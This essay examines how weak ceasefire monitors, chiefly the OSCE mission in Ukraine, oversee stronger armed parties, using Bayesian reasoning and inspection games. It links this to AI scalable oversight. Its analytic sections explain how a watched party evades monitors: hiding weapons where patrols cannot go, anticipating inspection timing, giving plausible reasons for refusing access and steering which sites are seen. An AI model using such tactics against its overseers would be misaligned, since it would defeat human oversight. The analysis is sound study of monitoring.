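# How weak monitors have overseen stronger parties in ceasefire verification, and what carries over to AI oversight

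## Who ceasefire monitors are and how the parties outmatch them

A ceasefire is an arrangement in which the parties to a conflict, whether states or armed groups, stop organised violence temporarily or permanently. Settling the underlying dispute requires a peace agreement, which may come years later or never. Ceasefire monitors are third parties who check whether the sides are keeping to the ceasefire and report what they find. They are usually few and unarmed, and they work in territory controlled by the armies they monitor.

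Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham (2021), in *Ceasefire monitoring*, define "ceasefire" broadly to include truces, humanitarian pauses and "windows of silence", which are short local halts in the shooting. They add that mediators tend to keep the term for a formal agreement between two or more parties, with a time limit and with monitoring or verification attached. The broad sense is more useful for counting, and Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset*, used it and found 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020.

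Most ceasefires have no monitors. Roughly a third of the 2,107 ceasefires between 1989 and 2018 had formal provisions for monitoring, according to Verjee (2025), in *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring*, who takes the figure from Palik, Rustad and Methi (2020), in *Conflict Trends*. Bara, Clayton and Rustad (2021), in *Understanding Ceasefires*, similarly report that about 70 per cent had no such provision, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since Siri Aas Rustad worked on all three studies. Verjee also points out that some agreements call for monitors but nobody sends them, so the share of ceasefires with monitors on the ground must be lower than a third.

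The United Nations once did most ceasefire monitoring. Regional bodies are now as likely to do it, according to Bara and colleagues. The parties also often monitor the ceasefire themselves, either alone or in a joint commission with outsiders.

Monitoring and verification are different activities, although the job titles "observer", "monitor" and "verifier" are used almost interchangeably. Richard Holbrooke, the American envoy who negotiated the 1998 Kosovo mission, preferred "verification" because it sounded more intrusive. Monitoring is general observation of whether the parties comply, which in Kemp's *Enabling Peace* (2026) includes watching by eye or by instrument, on the spot or from a distance. Verification means checking whether a party has carried out a specific commitment, such as pulling its heavy guns back behind a line. The two usually go together, but Northern Ireland had verification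 without monitoring and the Philippines had monitoring without verification. Verification requires more information. Reporting shelling takes little more than a safe place to watch from, but confirming that a party has withdrawn its guns requires knowing how many it had at the start.

Neither normally includes enforcement. If the parties have set up an oversight body, monitors report to it, and it decides whether an incident was a violation and what should follow. Only a few verification bodies can impose sanctions.

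### The mission in Ukraine

*Ceasefire monitoring under fire* (Verjee, 2022) describes the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine (SMM) as the world's largest dedicated third-party ceasefire monitoring operation, though it was not designed for that purpose. The 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and Ukraine, agreed on the mission by consensus on 21 March 2014, days after Russia annexed Crimea. They gave it a loose mandate to reduce tensions across Ukraine. War then broke out in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk between Ukraine and armed groups that Russia backed. In the Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015, the signatories gave the mission the new tasks of monitoring a ceasefire there and checking that both sides withdrew their heavy weapons from the contact line between them. According to *A Peaceful Presence*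 (2021), the OSCE's history of the mission's first five years, the 2014 contact line ran for 482 kilometres through a conflict zone almost the size of Switzerland. The SMM grew from 100 monitors to about 800, and towards the end it still had almost 700 among a staff of more than 1,300. The parties had promised the monitors freedom of movement but often withheld it. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022 and blocked the renewal of the mandate on 31 March. Four weeks later, the OSCE (2022) announced that it would close the mission.

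### An ordinary week

Much of the monitors' work was driving, listening and writing. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia blocks extension of OSCE monitoring mission to Ukraine* reports that they carried out nearly 18,000 patrols in 2021, or about 340 a week. Near the contact line, patrols took up positions by day and logged each explosion and burst of fire, with its estimated distance and direction. On 11 August 2016, for example, monitors in Avdiivka, north of Donetsk, recorded hearing 25 explosions that they could locate but not identify, along with small-arms and heavy-machine-gun fire, all somewhere to the south and south-east.

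Other patrols went to inspect the sites where the parties said they had stored their withdrawn weapons, and three small areas from which both sides had promised to pull back their troops. On the day covered by one OSCE *Daily report*, monitors also visited four pairs of civilian checkpoints and a border crossing, and faced restrictions at a weapons holding area and three other checkpoints. Monitors used cameras and drones to watch some of the places that patrols could not reach, especially after dark.

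Monitors spent a good part of the week talking to the two sides. Engineers could repair a water main or power line near the front only after commanders on both sides agreed to hold their fire. The mission arranged about 400 of these "windows of silence" in 2021, or seven to eight a week. For some years, monitors could also raise blocked roads and shelling with a joint office of Russian and Ukrainian officers, until the Russian contingent left in December 2017.

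Ten regional teams sent their notes to a reporting unit in Kyiv, officials in Vienna checked the text, and the OSCE published a report every day. Monitors recorded what they had seen and heard but did not say who was to blame. In the fortnight to 12 December 2021, the OSCE (2021) counted 7,322 ceasefire violations, almost exactly as many as in the fortnight before, and 57 restrictions on the monitors' movement. In the two weeks to 19 September, the OSCE (2021) counted 3,742 violations. All these totals depend on where the monitors and cameras were, so a village that no patrol could enter adds nothing to the count, just as a quiet village does.

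### Weak in force, in information and in authority

A monitor can be weaker than the party it watches because it has less force, knows less, or has less say over whether and where monitoring takes place. Fixing one of these weaknesses often does nothing to fix another.

The parties outmatch monitors most plainly in force. The Kosovo Verification Mission, which the OSCE sent in late 1998, had about 1,400 unarmed verifiers at its largest, in a province where Yugoslavia kept more than 20,000 soldiers and police. The verifiers could not have stopped a battalion, and their job did not require it, but the imbalance also meant that they could not stay when the danger grew. In March 1999, when there was most to observe, the whole mission left Kosovo because fighting was spreading and NATO was about to bomb.

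The SMM had the same problem, though less dramatically. Armed groups abducted eight of its monitors in 2014 and held them for about a month. It sent out no night patrols in the conflict zone because the parties gave no security guarantees for them, even though there were often many violations at night. For the same reason, it never moved into some of the forward bases it had planned. Its lack of force therefore left gaps in its record, especially where the fighting was heaviest.

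A former member of the SMM's leadership, whom Friedrich and Mackiewicz (2025) interviewed for *Presence without Power*, doubted that arming the monitors would have helped, asking what use a gun would be against artillery. Others believe light arms would make monitors safer and deter some violators. The artillery argument seems stronger for a front like Ukraine's, but it is less clearly right when a monitor faces a single hostile sentry at a checkpoint.

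The parties knew far more about their own forces than the monitors did. A commander knows where the brigade's guns were last night and where they are to go tomorrow. The SMM's 700 to 800 monitors had to work this out from outside, for two sides that together kept tens of thousands of soldiers in the area. In September 2015 the parties agreed to hand over baseline information, meaning the numbers, types and locations of their heavy weapons. By 2019, four years after the main Minsk agreement, they still had not done so. Monitors could therefore count the howitzers in a storage yard but could not tell what share of a party's howitzers these were. The OSCE acknowledges in its history that the mission could monitor the weapons a party declared withdrawn but could not verify the withdrawal. The mission instead kept its own running inventories, based on what its patrols had seen.

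The agreements also made monitoring harder because they neither defined a ceasefire violation nor fixed the contact line precisely, as Friedrich and Mackiewicz note. A monitor who found a tank could still be unsure whether it was in the wrong place. More patrols would have helped monitors learn the parties' positions much more than their intentions. A large part of the force that invaded Ukraine in 2022 assembled in Russia and Belarus, where the SMM had no mandate to monitor.

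Finally, monitors depend on the parties' consent, so a party can weaken a mission without using force. The Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission had about 60 monitors from the Nordic countries, placed between a government army of more than 100,000 and the Tamil Tigers, an insurgent force with its own navy. When the European Union listed the Tigers as a terrorist organisation in 2006, the Tigers responded by refusing to accept monitors from EU states any longer. Sweden, Finland and Denmark, which supplied well over half of the mission, withdrew their monitors. In South Sudan the government expelled Verjee, who was then working for the body that oversaw the ceasefire institutions, a few months before the peace agreement collapsed in 2016. The SMM needed consent at every level, from the sentries who let monitors through checkpoints to the yearly vote in Vienna, where Russia, which denied being a party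 to the war, had the same veto as every other member. Kemp is hopeful about drones and sensors but expects that monitors will still need the parties' agreement to use them.

Bad planning does not fully explain why monitors are weak. A party would soon stop seeing monitors as neutral if they could punish it, and Buchanan and colleagues warn that the safety of monitors and the people who talk to them often depends on looking neutral. The governments that send unarmed monitors also like the low cost and low political risk. Monitors largely have to be weak to be let in, and sending more of them does not remove that weakness. When the ceasefire in Ukraine kept failing, the OSCE states sent more monitors, which Friedrich and Mackiewicz see as a way to appear to act when the will to stop the fighting was missing.

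Other missions have combined these weaknesses in other proportions. The numbers below are approximate; "up to" marks an authorised ceiling.

| Mission | Years | Monitors | Parties watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, Korea | from 1953 | 20 inspection teams of at least four officers | UN Command; North Korea and China |
| Sinai Field Mission (United States) | 1976–1982 | up to 200 | Egypt; Israel |
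| UN Interim Force in Lebanon | from 1978 | 10,000 armed peacekeepers (2024) | Israel; Hezbollah |
| Kosovo Verification Mission | 1998–1999 | 1,400 | Yugoslavia; Kosovo Liberation Army |
| Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission | 2002–2008 | 60 | Government; Tamil Tigers |
| UN Mission in Nepal | 2007–2011 | up to 186 arms monitors | Nepal Army; Maoist army |
| South Sudan monitoring mechanisms | from 2014 | a dozen field teams | Government; armed opposition groups |
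| UN mission in Hodeidah, Yemen | from 2019 | up to 75 | Government; Houthis |
| Civil-Military Coordination Center, Gaza | from 2025 | 200 US personnel | Israel; Hamas |

The force in Lebanon was armed and many times larger than most of the others, but it too needed the parties' cooperation to see inside a building. The Americans in the Sinai were a couple of hundred civilians, but Egypt and Israel both wanted the United States involved, and neither could easily turn the Americans away.

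### What a weak monitor can still find out

Monitored ceasefires tend to last longer than others, and the usual explanations involve information. Verjee lists three: monitoring gives the parties more to lose from a violation, helps them tell an accident from an attack, and makes cheating harder to hide. All three depend on the monitors' findings being credible. They may not be when the party under observation decides which road is open, knows when the patrol will arrive and has had all night to hide evidence. If the patrol then reports no violations, the party may have complied or may only have prepared well for the visit.

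The question is which arrangements still give monitors information that a stronger party can neither suppress nor fake. People who oversee AI systems face a similar question once a system can do work they cannot fully check. Researchers call work on this problem scalable oversight, and in some of their experiments a weaker AI system replaces the human overseer.

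## What a weak monitor's findings prove, worked out with numbers

A quiet patrol is evidence of compliance only if a violation would have made a quiet patrol less likely. The same test applies to a sighting, an empty camera recording or a refusal at a checkpoint. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of the finding if the party is violating, divided by its probability if the party is complying. A ratio above 1 is evidence of a violation, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of compliance. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a finding with a ratio of exactly 1 neutral, and such a finding should not change any reader's belief.

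Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. The reader takes the odds of a violation before the finding and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. With V for violation, C for compliance and E for the finding:

P(V | E) / P(C | E) = [P(V) / P(C)] × [P(E | V) / P(E | C)]

Suppose a reader puts the chance of a violation at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and a patrol detects 30% of violations and never raises a false alarm. The patrol reports "nothing seen" 70% of the time if the party is violating and 100% of the time if it is complying. That report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7, which lowers the reader's estimate to 0.7/1.7, or about 41%. A sighting by the same patrol would prove a violation, because the patrol never raises a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, a sighting would multiply the odds by only 3 (30%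 divided by 10%) and raise the estimate to 75%.

Sending the patrol again helps less when every visit misses the same violators. If each visit had an independent 30% chance of detecting a violation, ten quiet visits would cut the estimated probability of a violation from 50% to under 3%. But suppose half of all violators keep their guns where no patrol may go, and the other half keep them where a patrol finds them 60% of the time. A single visit still detects 30% of violations on average, but ten quiet visits now cut the probability only to 33%. A hundred would bring it no lower, because patrols can't find guns in places they may not enter.

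### When a refusal is evidence

When a commander turns a patrol back, the refusal is also evidence. If violators deny access 60% of the time and compliers 20%, violators are three times as likely to deny access, so one denial raises the belief in a violation from 50% to 75%. Under the same assumptions, violators let the patrol in 40% of the time and compliers 80%, so being admitted lowers the belief from 50% to 33% before the monitors have inspected anything.

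If compliers and violators refuse equally often, perhaps because the road really is mined, a refusal proves nothing. A violator therefore does best to give a reason that compliers also give often. Monitors can respond by removing the innocent reasons, for instance by getting the road cleared. If compliers then refuse only 5% of the time and violators still refuse 60%, the ratio rises to 12, and one refusal raises the monitor's belief that the party is violating to 92%. The 57 restrictions that the OSCE counted in one fortnight of 2021 are also hard to interpret, because their meaning depends on how many a complying party would have imposed.

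Readers who start with different beliefs will end with different ones, but a finding should move their beliefs in the same direction. Milgrom proves more generally that if one finding is more favourable than another, it is more favourable for every reader who is not already certain. The table applies the rates above to a trusting, an undecided and a suspicious reader.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a violation, from 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
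|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol sees nothing | 0.7 | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| Party grants access | 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| Party denies access | 3 | 25% | 75% | 96% |
| Party denies access, as compliers do equally often | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

### Why silence is not always bad news

Economists have a stronger result, under which any refusal would be damning. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box of 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may state a minimum or stay silent, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, if the seller stays silent, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. Milgrom reaches the same result in what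 he calls a persuasion game, where the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

If ceasefires worked like this, a party with a clean depot would open it at once. A party with one stray howitzer would open its depot too, so that nobody would think it had ten. Only the worst violator would refuse access, so a single denial would prove a violation. In the example above, compliers deny access 20% of the time because the assumptions behind the result often fail.

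Disclosure must not hurt the party, but an army that shows monitors its gun positions may also be showing them to the enemy. In Grossman's analysis, when disclosure is too expensive and sellers have no substitute such as a warranty, buyers cannot tell which sellers are good and treat them all as average. The party must also know what it is withholding, which a commander with loosely controlled militias may not. It must be unable to fake what it shows, but it may be able to move the howitzer out the night before. Finally, it must want the reader's good opinion, as a seller always does, but a party preparing an offensive may not.

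The hardest assumption for monitors to meet is that they can tell when a party is withholding something. Milgrom's buyer can in effect check the claim "I have reported everything I know," but a monitor who has never heard of a depot cannot notice that nobody has offered to show it. A party's silence is therefore most informative about places where the monitor already has a right to an answer.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, if a mission has time to inspect only five of forty depots and lets the host choose them, it will see the cleanest five and learn little about the other thirty-five. This is a good reason for monitors to choose the depots themselves.

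### How likely detection must be to deter

Since the early 1960s, when the United States was considering arms control treaties, game theorists have studied how inspectors should choose what to check. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, gave the inspector a fixed number of checks to spread over, for example, a weapons factory's output or a series of seismic events that might be nuclear tests. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the assumption that one side's loss is always the other's gain, and allowed the inspector to announce a plan in advance. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) explain in their survey, *Inspection games*, that these models differ from ordinary quality control because the party under inspection can manipulate the data.

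In the simplest version, a party gets nothing for complying, gains b from an undetected violation and loses c if the inspector catches it. If the probability of detection is p, a violation is worth (1 − p)b − pc on average. The party therefore violates when p is below b/(b + c) and complies when p is above it. With b = 1 and c = 4, this threshold is 20%. With c = 0, it is 100%, so only guaranteed detection deters. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition in terms of the largest probability of a missed violation at which the party still complies.

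A weak monitor can meet a 20% threshold even if it misses almost four violations in five. But it controls neither the gain b nor the loss c. The loss depends on how others respond to the monitor's report, and there may be none if the report does not say who fired. The gain depends on the party's plans. If a party is about to launch an offensive worth b = 20 and c is still 4, the threshold is 83%, which a mission that detects 30% of violations cannot meet.

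Officials and political scientists have often objected that such models treat a state as a potential cheat even after it has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that we can show compliance is a party's best choice only by working out what it would get by cheating. That seems right, and doing the calculation doesn't amount to accusing the party of cheating. A more serious problem is that b and c are guesses, and a monitor that underestimates b will believe it is deterring a party when it is not.

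### Why a weak inspector should choose at random

Suppose a party has ten depots and hides guns in one of them, and a patrol that visits the right depot always finds the guns. If the mission picks three depots at random to inspect, the chance of detection is 30% wherever the guns are, which is above the 20% threshold. If it visits the same three every week, the party can hide the guns in one of the other seven with no risk of detection.

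Timing is harder, because the party can usually see when an inspection has taken place. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for the best schedule in games like Dresher's. With two days and one inspection, and again with b = 1 and c = 4, a party that knows the day of the inspection violates on the other day and gains 1. The inspector does best to inspect on the first day with probability 1/6 and otherwise wait until the second, which cuts the party's average gain from 1 to 1/6. A party that violates on the first day gains 1 with probability 5/6 and loses 4 with probability 1/6, which averages 1/6. A party that waits gains 1 only if the inspector has already used the inspection, which also averages 1/6.

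The inspector should wait so often because an early visit leaves the party free to violate on the second day. If the party could not tell whether the inspection had taken place, the inspector could toss a coin, and a 50% risk on either day would deter the party altogether. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, similarly distinguish on-site inspections, which the party can observe, from remote surveillance, which it may not be able to. Von Stengel's paper also shows that the best probability of inspecting does not depend on how many violations the inspector has already missed, which suits a monitor that knows little.

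Announcing the probability in public also helps. Without a commitment, the party violates some of the time, because the only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random. If the inspector expected compliance, it would stop inspecting, the party would start to violate, and the inspector would have to come back. Maschler noticed that only the inspector can announce its plan, since a party that has promised to comply cannot openly threaten to break its word. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to a "roulette wheel" whose odds others can verify, the party complies for as long as inspections remain. The inspector publishes the odds but keeps the dates secret. In the two-day example, the party cheats only if an early visit has used up the inspection, which happens one time in six. A mission that makes a new random draw every day, with a chance of detection above 20% each time,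 cannot run out of inspections.

Commitment also helps when inspectors make mistakes. False alarms harm both the inspector and a complying party. In Avenhaus's basic model, they also make steady compliance unstable, because an inspector that trusts the party to comply would rather not inspect. Compliance becomes stable again if the inspector always inspects and credibly announces how many false alarms it will tolerate to catch more violations.

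Both devices fail if the party can see the inspector coming. Avenhaus applied the theory to ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the right share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine, or one in twenty if the fine is twenty times the fare. The actual figures roughly met this condition, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers recognising the inspectors before they could check anyone. A party that controls the roads has a stronger defence, since it can turn the patrol back. If a visit detects 30% of violations but violators refuse 60% of visits, the detection rate falls to 12%. That is below the 20% threshold, so the mission no longer deters violations unless refusing access also carries a penalty.

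### Informing without deterring

In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, the game theorist Akira Okada notes that the best schedule for detecting a violation early depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. Deterrence also depends on political ones, namely what the monitored party stands to gain and lose.

A monitor can therefore deter violations without revealing much about whether they occur, or the reverse. One that detects 90% of violations deters no one if nobody punishes them, but a report of no violations still lowers the probability of a violation from 50% to 9%, and a reported sighting proves one if the monitor never raises false alarms. A monitor that detects only 30% deters fully when c is four times b, although a report of no violations lowers the probability only to 41%. A reader who knows that the penalty is that heavy has good reason to expect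 compliance, but almost entirely because of the penalty rather than the patrol's report. If the reader has misjudged the penalty, a few reports of no violations will do little to correct the mistake.

*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) divides treaty partners into compliers, violators and "deterrables", who comply only if they fear detection. The other side does not know which kind it faces, and sometimes its best choice is not to verify at all. Monitoring can change only the deterrables' behaviour. Against a determined violator, it can at most provide a warning, which the other side can use to move its troops or evacuate a village.

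## The access monitors are promised and the access they get

The refusal rates in the examples above were made up, but real ones exist for the SMM, because its mandate required it to report every restriction on its movement. The same mandate promised monitors safe and secure access throughout Ukraine. According to the OSCE's *Restrictions to SMM's freedom of movement and other impediments*, which covers the first half of 2016, the signatories of the Minsk agreements agreed in September 2015 that commanders on both sides should ensure safe access, that any restriction was itself a violation, and that the sides would respond rapidly when the mission reported one. They also gave monitors the right to inspect withdrawn weapons at random and without notice, much as inspection theory recommends.

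### From the mandate to the checkpoint

Russia helped write the SMM's mandate and joined the consensus that adopted it, but on the same day it attached a statement that Crimea was now Russian and therefore outside the mission's area. Ukraine, the United States and Canada replied with statements of their own. The European Union issued none, apparently because its members could not agree, according to *Achievements and Limitations of the OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (2021) by SCEEUS, a research centre in Stockholm. Russia never let the SMM into Crimea.

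In the conflict zone, access depended on whoever controlled the road. In March 2015, one commander tapped his rifle and told a patrol that "Mr. Kalashnikov decides who goes where". More often, the men at the barrier cited orders from their superiors, so monitors could not tell whether a sergeant or someone far above him had refused them. Sometimes monitors found a weapons site locked and nobody there to open it. Early in 2018, a Ukrainian officer turned a patrol away from a compound in Donske because the patrol had not arranged the visit with his superiors, although the parties had agreed to unannounced inspections.

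Outright refusals made up 56 per cent of restrictions in the first half of 2016. Another 23 per cent were conditions, under which a patrol could pass if it accepted an escort, showed the monitors' national passports or let guards search its vehicles. On 68 occasions Russian-backed fighters, mostly in Luhansk region, demanded to see the patrol plan and turned the monitors back when they refused. A patrol that accepts such a condition reaches its destination but loses the element of surprise. The OSCE complained that escorts and long waits near the Russian border let the armed groups know where a patrol was heading.

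Delays can restrict access, just as conditions can. The news agency UNIAN reported that guards at Olenivka held seven monitors for almost two hours while seeking authorisation from their superiors. The mission counted a wait as a restriction only if it seemed unreasonably long, and the Minsk texts set no time limit.

A patrol that could not get through appealed to the joint office of Russian and Ukrainian officers, and sometimes this worked. In June 2016 a Ukrainian soldier near Yurkivka demanded a special permit, the mission called the office, and the patrol drove on after 12 minutes. That spring, demands for passports at two checkpoints in Donetsk region had led to 50 restrictions in about six weeks. The demands stopped in May after the mission repeatedly raised them.

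But in the second half of 2017 the office secured access in only about 30 of more than 300 cases, according to the OSCE's *Restrictions of SMM's freedom of movement and other impediments* (2018). At a checkpoint near Novoazovsk that July, the office's Russian chief of staff came in person. The patrol waited three hours while civilian and military-type vehicles drove past, and the armed men still refused to let it through. Either the Russian officer had no authority over them or he chose not to use it. After Russia withdrew its officers in December, the mission could complain about the Russian-backed side only to the armed groups that were blocking it.

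### What the counts show

The table gives the mission's totals for the periods in which it published detailed reports. Two periods cover a full year and the others cover six months. The 2020 figures exclude drone jamming.

| Period | Restrictions | Share outside government control | Border visits restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2016 | 692 | 80% | 82 of 253 |
| July 2016–June 2017 | about 970 | 72% | 58 of more than 800 |
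| July 2017–June 2018 | 758 | 87% | 151 of about 690 |
| July–December 2018 | 720 | 75% | 111 of 207 |
| January–June 2020 | 659 | 96% | 61 of 243 |
| July–December 2020 | 193 | 93% | 36 of 160 |

The OSCE's monitors in Ukraine faced 1,178 restrictions on their movement in 2018, about a third more than in 2017 (OSCE, *2018 Trends and observations*), and almost 850 in 2020 (Ukrinform, *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year*, 2021).

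The steep fall in restrictions in late 2020 is weak evidence that the roads had opened. The OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's freedom of movement and other impediments* (2021) explains that the pandemic had cut the number of patrols in the east by about a quarter, and that the mission sent fewer of them to the places where guards usually stopped them. One checkpoint, near Verkhnoshyrokivske, accounted for 108 restrictions in the first half of the year but only three in the second, when it stayed shut throughout and patrols stopped trying it after early July. Because a closed road adds little to the total once patrols stop trying it, the rate per attempt is a better guide. In the southern part of Donetsk region outside government control, about 61 per cent of patrols still met a restriction.

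The gap between the two sides remains after this correction. In Donetsk region in late 2020, the mission ran twice as many patrols on the government side as on the other, 1,727 against 861. Ukrainian forces refused access six times and the Russian-backed groups 83 times. That is one refusal for every 288 patrols on the government side and one for every ten on the other.

Ukrainian forces refused access more often where weapons were involved. In the first half of 2016 they imposed 14 per cent of all restrictions but 29 per cent of those at weapons sites and suspected weapons compounds. When a side rarely stops patrols, a refusal is stronger evidence that it is hiding something. On 9 May 2016 Ukrainian soldiers kept monitors out of a compound in Dmytrivka where, a few days earlier, a patrol had seen six howitzers that should have been further back. In October 2018 they refused monitors entry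 to a farm compound two days after a drone had spotted artillery there.

There are similar cases on the other side. In February 2016 an armed man turned a patrol away from a shooting range at Buhaivka, and aerial images showed 12 howitzers there the next day. In June 2018 monitors followed what looked like fresh tank tracks to a compound in Zaichenko, where guards refused them entry. The armed groups then set up a new checkpoint nearby. The OSCE's *Restrictions of SMM's freedom of movement and other impediments* (2019) reports that they turned patrols back there 88 times in the second half of 2018. In those six months the mission got into the village of Sakhanka, from which it often heard reports of shelling, only three times.

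In 2016 the OSCE concluded from cases like these that it could only assume any deliberate restriction was meant to conceal something. Ukrinform's *Kyiv demands Moscow stop intimidating OSCE observers* (2017) reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry went further a year later and called the purpose of the restrictions "obvious". The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because monitors learned of howitzers behind a closed gate only when they had another way of seeing them, and nobody counted the closed gates that had nothing behind them.

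Comparing the timing of restrictions and shooting is a better test, but the results are mixed. Around Yasynuvata, restrictions multiplied in the spring of 2016 as the shooting increased, and almost stopped during an Easter truce. In 2018, however, recorded ceasefire violations fell by about 22 per cent while restrictions rose by a third. Guards may have been hiding things other than shooting, such as weapons and traffic across the border, where many of that year's refusals occurred.

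### Mines and other good reasons

Guards cited demining, military exercises, special operations and the monitors' own safety when they refused access. Civilian traffic sometimes cast doubt on these reasons. Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM reports on freedom of movement restrictions in Donbas* describes armed men north of Novoazovsk turning a patrol back on "orders from superiors" while civilian cars drove through in both directions. If a road is safe enough for civilians, danger does not explain closing it to monitors, although a commander may have some other reason.

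Mines were harder to dismiss as a reason for limiting access because the danger was real. In April 2017 an explosion, most likely from an anti-tank mine, killed Joseph Stone, a medic on an SMM patrol near Pryshyb, and injured two others. The mission then kept to asphalt and concrete roads, which put about half of the declared weapons sites out of reach. Monitors lost this access without any guard having to turn them away, and the mission did not count the mined roads it regularly encountered as restrictions.

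Both sides had promised to clear or fence off their mines. Neither answered when the mission asked in May 2017 for information on mined areas. In July 2017 they cleared a way along the road between Svitlodarsk and Debaltseve, which had been impassable since early 2015. Patrols used it 16 times over the following year, and each time the mission had to arrange the removal of mines that someone had put back. In the second half of 2020, monitors spotted more than 230 anti-tank mines they had not seen before on the government side and a similar number on the other.

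A low count of refusals doesn't necessarily mean that monitors have good access. In 2016, both sides agreed to pull back their troops from three areas, and from July to December 2020 the OSCE recorded no restriction on access to any of them. Yet mines still covered large parts of the area at Stanytsia Luhanska and the fields at Zolote, and Petrivske had no road through it, so monitors watched from the edges and with drones and cameras. Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE SMM reports "again only limited access" to disengagement areas in Donbas* quotes an earlier complaint in which the mission blamed the Ukrainian army and both armed groups for failing to guarantee its safety there.

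The pandemic gave the armed groups another reason to restrict access, and it was partly genuine. From March 2020 they stopped most crossings of the contact line, which split the mission into three parts that could barely reach one another. They later let patrols across if monitors showed negative tests, allowed guards to disinfect their vehicles or announced the crossing in advance. The first two conditions could plausibly have reduced infection, but advance notice mainly helped people who wanted to know when a patrol was coming.

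### The Russian border

Ukraine had lost control of 409 kilometres of its border with Russia, and weapons and soldiers could cross there to reach the armed groups. The first Minsk agreement provided for permanent monitoring of that stretch. Friedrich and Mackiewicz point out that the second agreement dropped this provision, which left the SMM with only its general right to go anywhere in Ukraine.

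The mission was able to visit the border but saw little of it. From February 2018, guards at four crossing points in Luhansk region routinely told patrols to leave five to 15 minutes after they arrived. In the second half of 2018, they and other armed men restricted more than half of all visits to the border. Even unhindered visits seldom lasted longer than an hour, because patrols spent most of the daylight driving. The mission needed security guarantees to open bases nearby, and the armed groups would not give them. The OSCE wrote that its observation of the border was neither comprehensive nor independent.

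A separate, smaller OSCE mission was stationed on the Russian side of the border at two checkpoints, Gukovo and Donetsk (the Russian town, not the Ukrainian city). According to SCEEUS, it could see 40 metres of the 409-kilometre stretch of border, and its observers could not walk freely even around the checkpoints. Russia cited their reports to support its claim that it was not involved in the war. The reports would have misled a reader who knew that the OSCE was monitoring the border but not how little of it the observers could see.

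### Publishing the refusal

The SMM could at least make each refusal public. Its daily report listed refusals in the opening summary, alongside ceasefire violations. On 22 December 2021 the OSCE (2021) recorded 564 ceasefire violations in Donetsk region and 49 in Luhansk region. It then reported that members of the armed formations, its term for the Russian-backed groups, had denied a patrol passage near Zolote and delayed another near Stanytsia Luhanska. Further down, the daily reports gave the place, what the guards had said and, often, what the monitors could see from outside. Every six or twelve months the mission totalled these entries.

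The mission said who had closed a road but not who had fired a shell. A monitor who hears an explosion at night must guess where it came from, while a monitor stopped at a barrier can see the person responsible. The parties had agreed that restricting monitors' access was a violation, so a blocked patrol had proof of one violation even if it had seen nothing else.

Publishing refusals worked less well when they involved no barrier. Hospital staff in areas outside government control declined to discuss casualties with monitors 30 times in the year to June 2018, often saying they needed permission from those in charge. Many other civilians kept silent because they feared the consequences, and the OSCE found such cases too hard to count.

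Offenders also faced few consequences after publication. The mission saw little sign that anyone disciplined the men who threatened its patrols, and the joint office's monthly follow-up consisted mostly of letters reminding commanders of the mandate.

Russia's last and most complete denial of access came in March 2022, when it objected in Vienna to extending the SMM's mandate and the monitors lost their right to be anywhere in Ukraine. Ukraine still wanted the mission, but an OSCE field mission needs the agreement of all 57 states as well as an invitation from the host country (Wittkowsky, 2022, *Preparing for Future OSCE Missions*). Härtel, Pisarenko and Umland (2021, *The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine*) had already warned that this rule wins acceptance for a mission by letting a party to the conflict help set its terms. The OSCE had evacuated the international staff about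 a month before Russia's objection, soon after the invasion began. Russian-backed forces detained several of their Ukrainian colleagues in occupied territory.

### Eritrea, Kashmir, Georgia and Lebanon

The UN Mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea (UNMEE) shows how a host can disable a mission without directly blocking its patrols. After the two countries' war of 1998 to 2000, UNMEE monitored a buffer zone 25 kilometres deep on the Eritrean side of the border. In October 2005 Eritrea banned the mission's helicopters. Without them the mission could not fly out its wounded, so it abandoned nearly half of its posts, and the UN estimated that it could no longer monitor more than half of the zone. In December 2007 Eritrea cut off the mission's fuel. The peacekeepers began to pull out within months, and the Security Council ended the mission in July 2008.

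Eritrea's grievance in 2005 was that Ethiopia would not accept an international commission's ruling on the border and that the UN was not making it comply. Its helicopter ban was probably not meant to hide an attack, and war was not imminent. Though badly weakened, the mission could still notice large events, and in October 2006 it reported that Eritrea had moved about 1,500 soldiers and 14 tanks into the zone.

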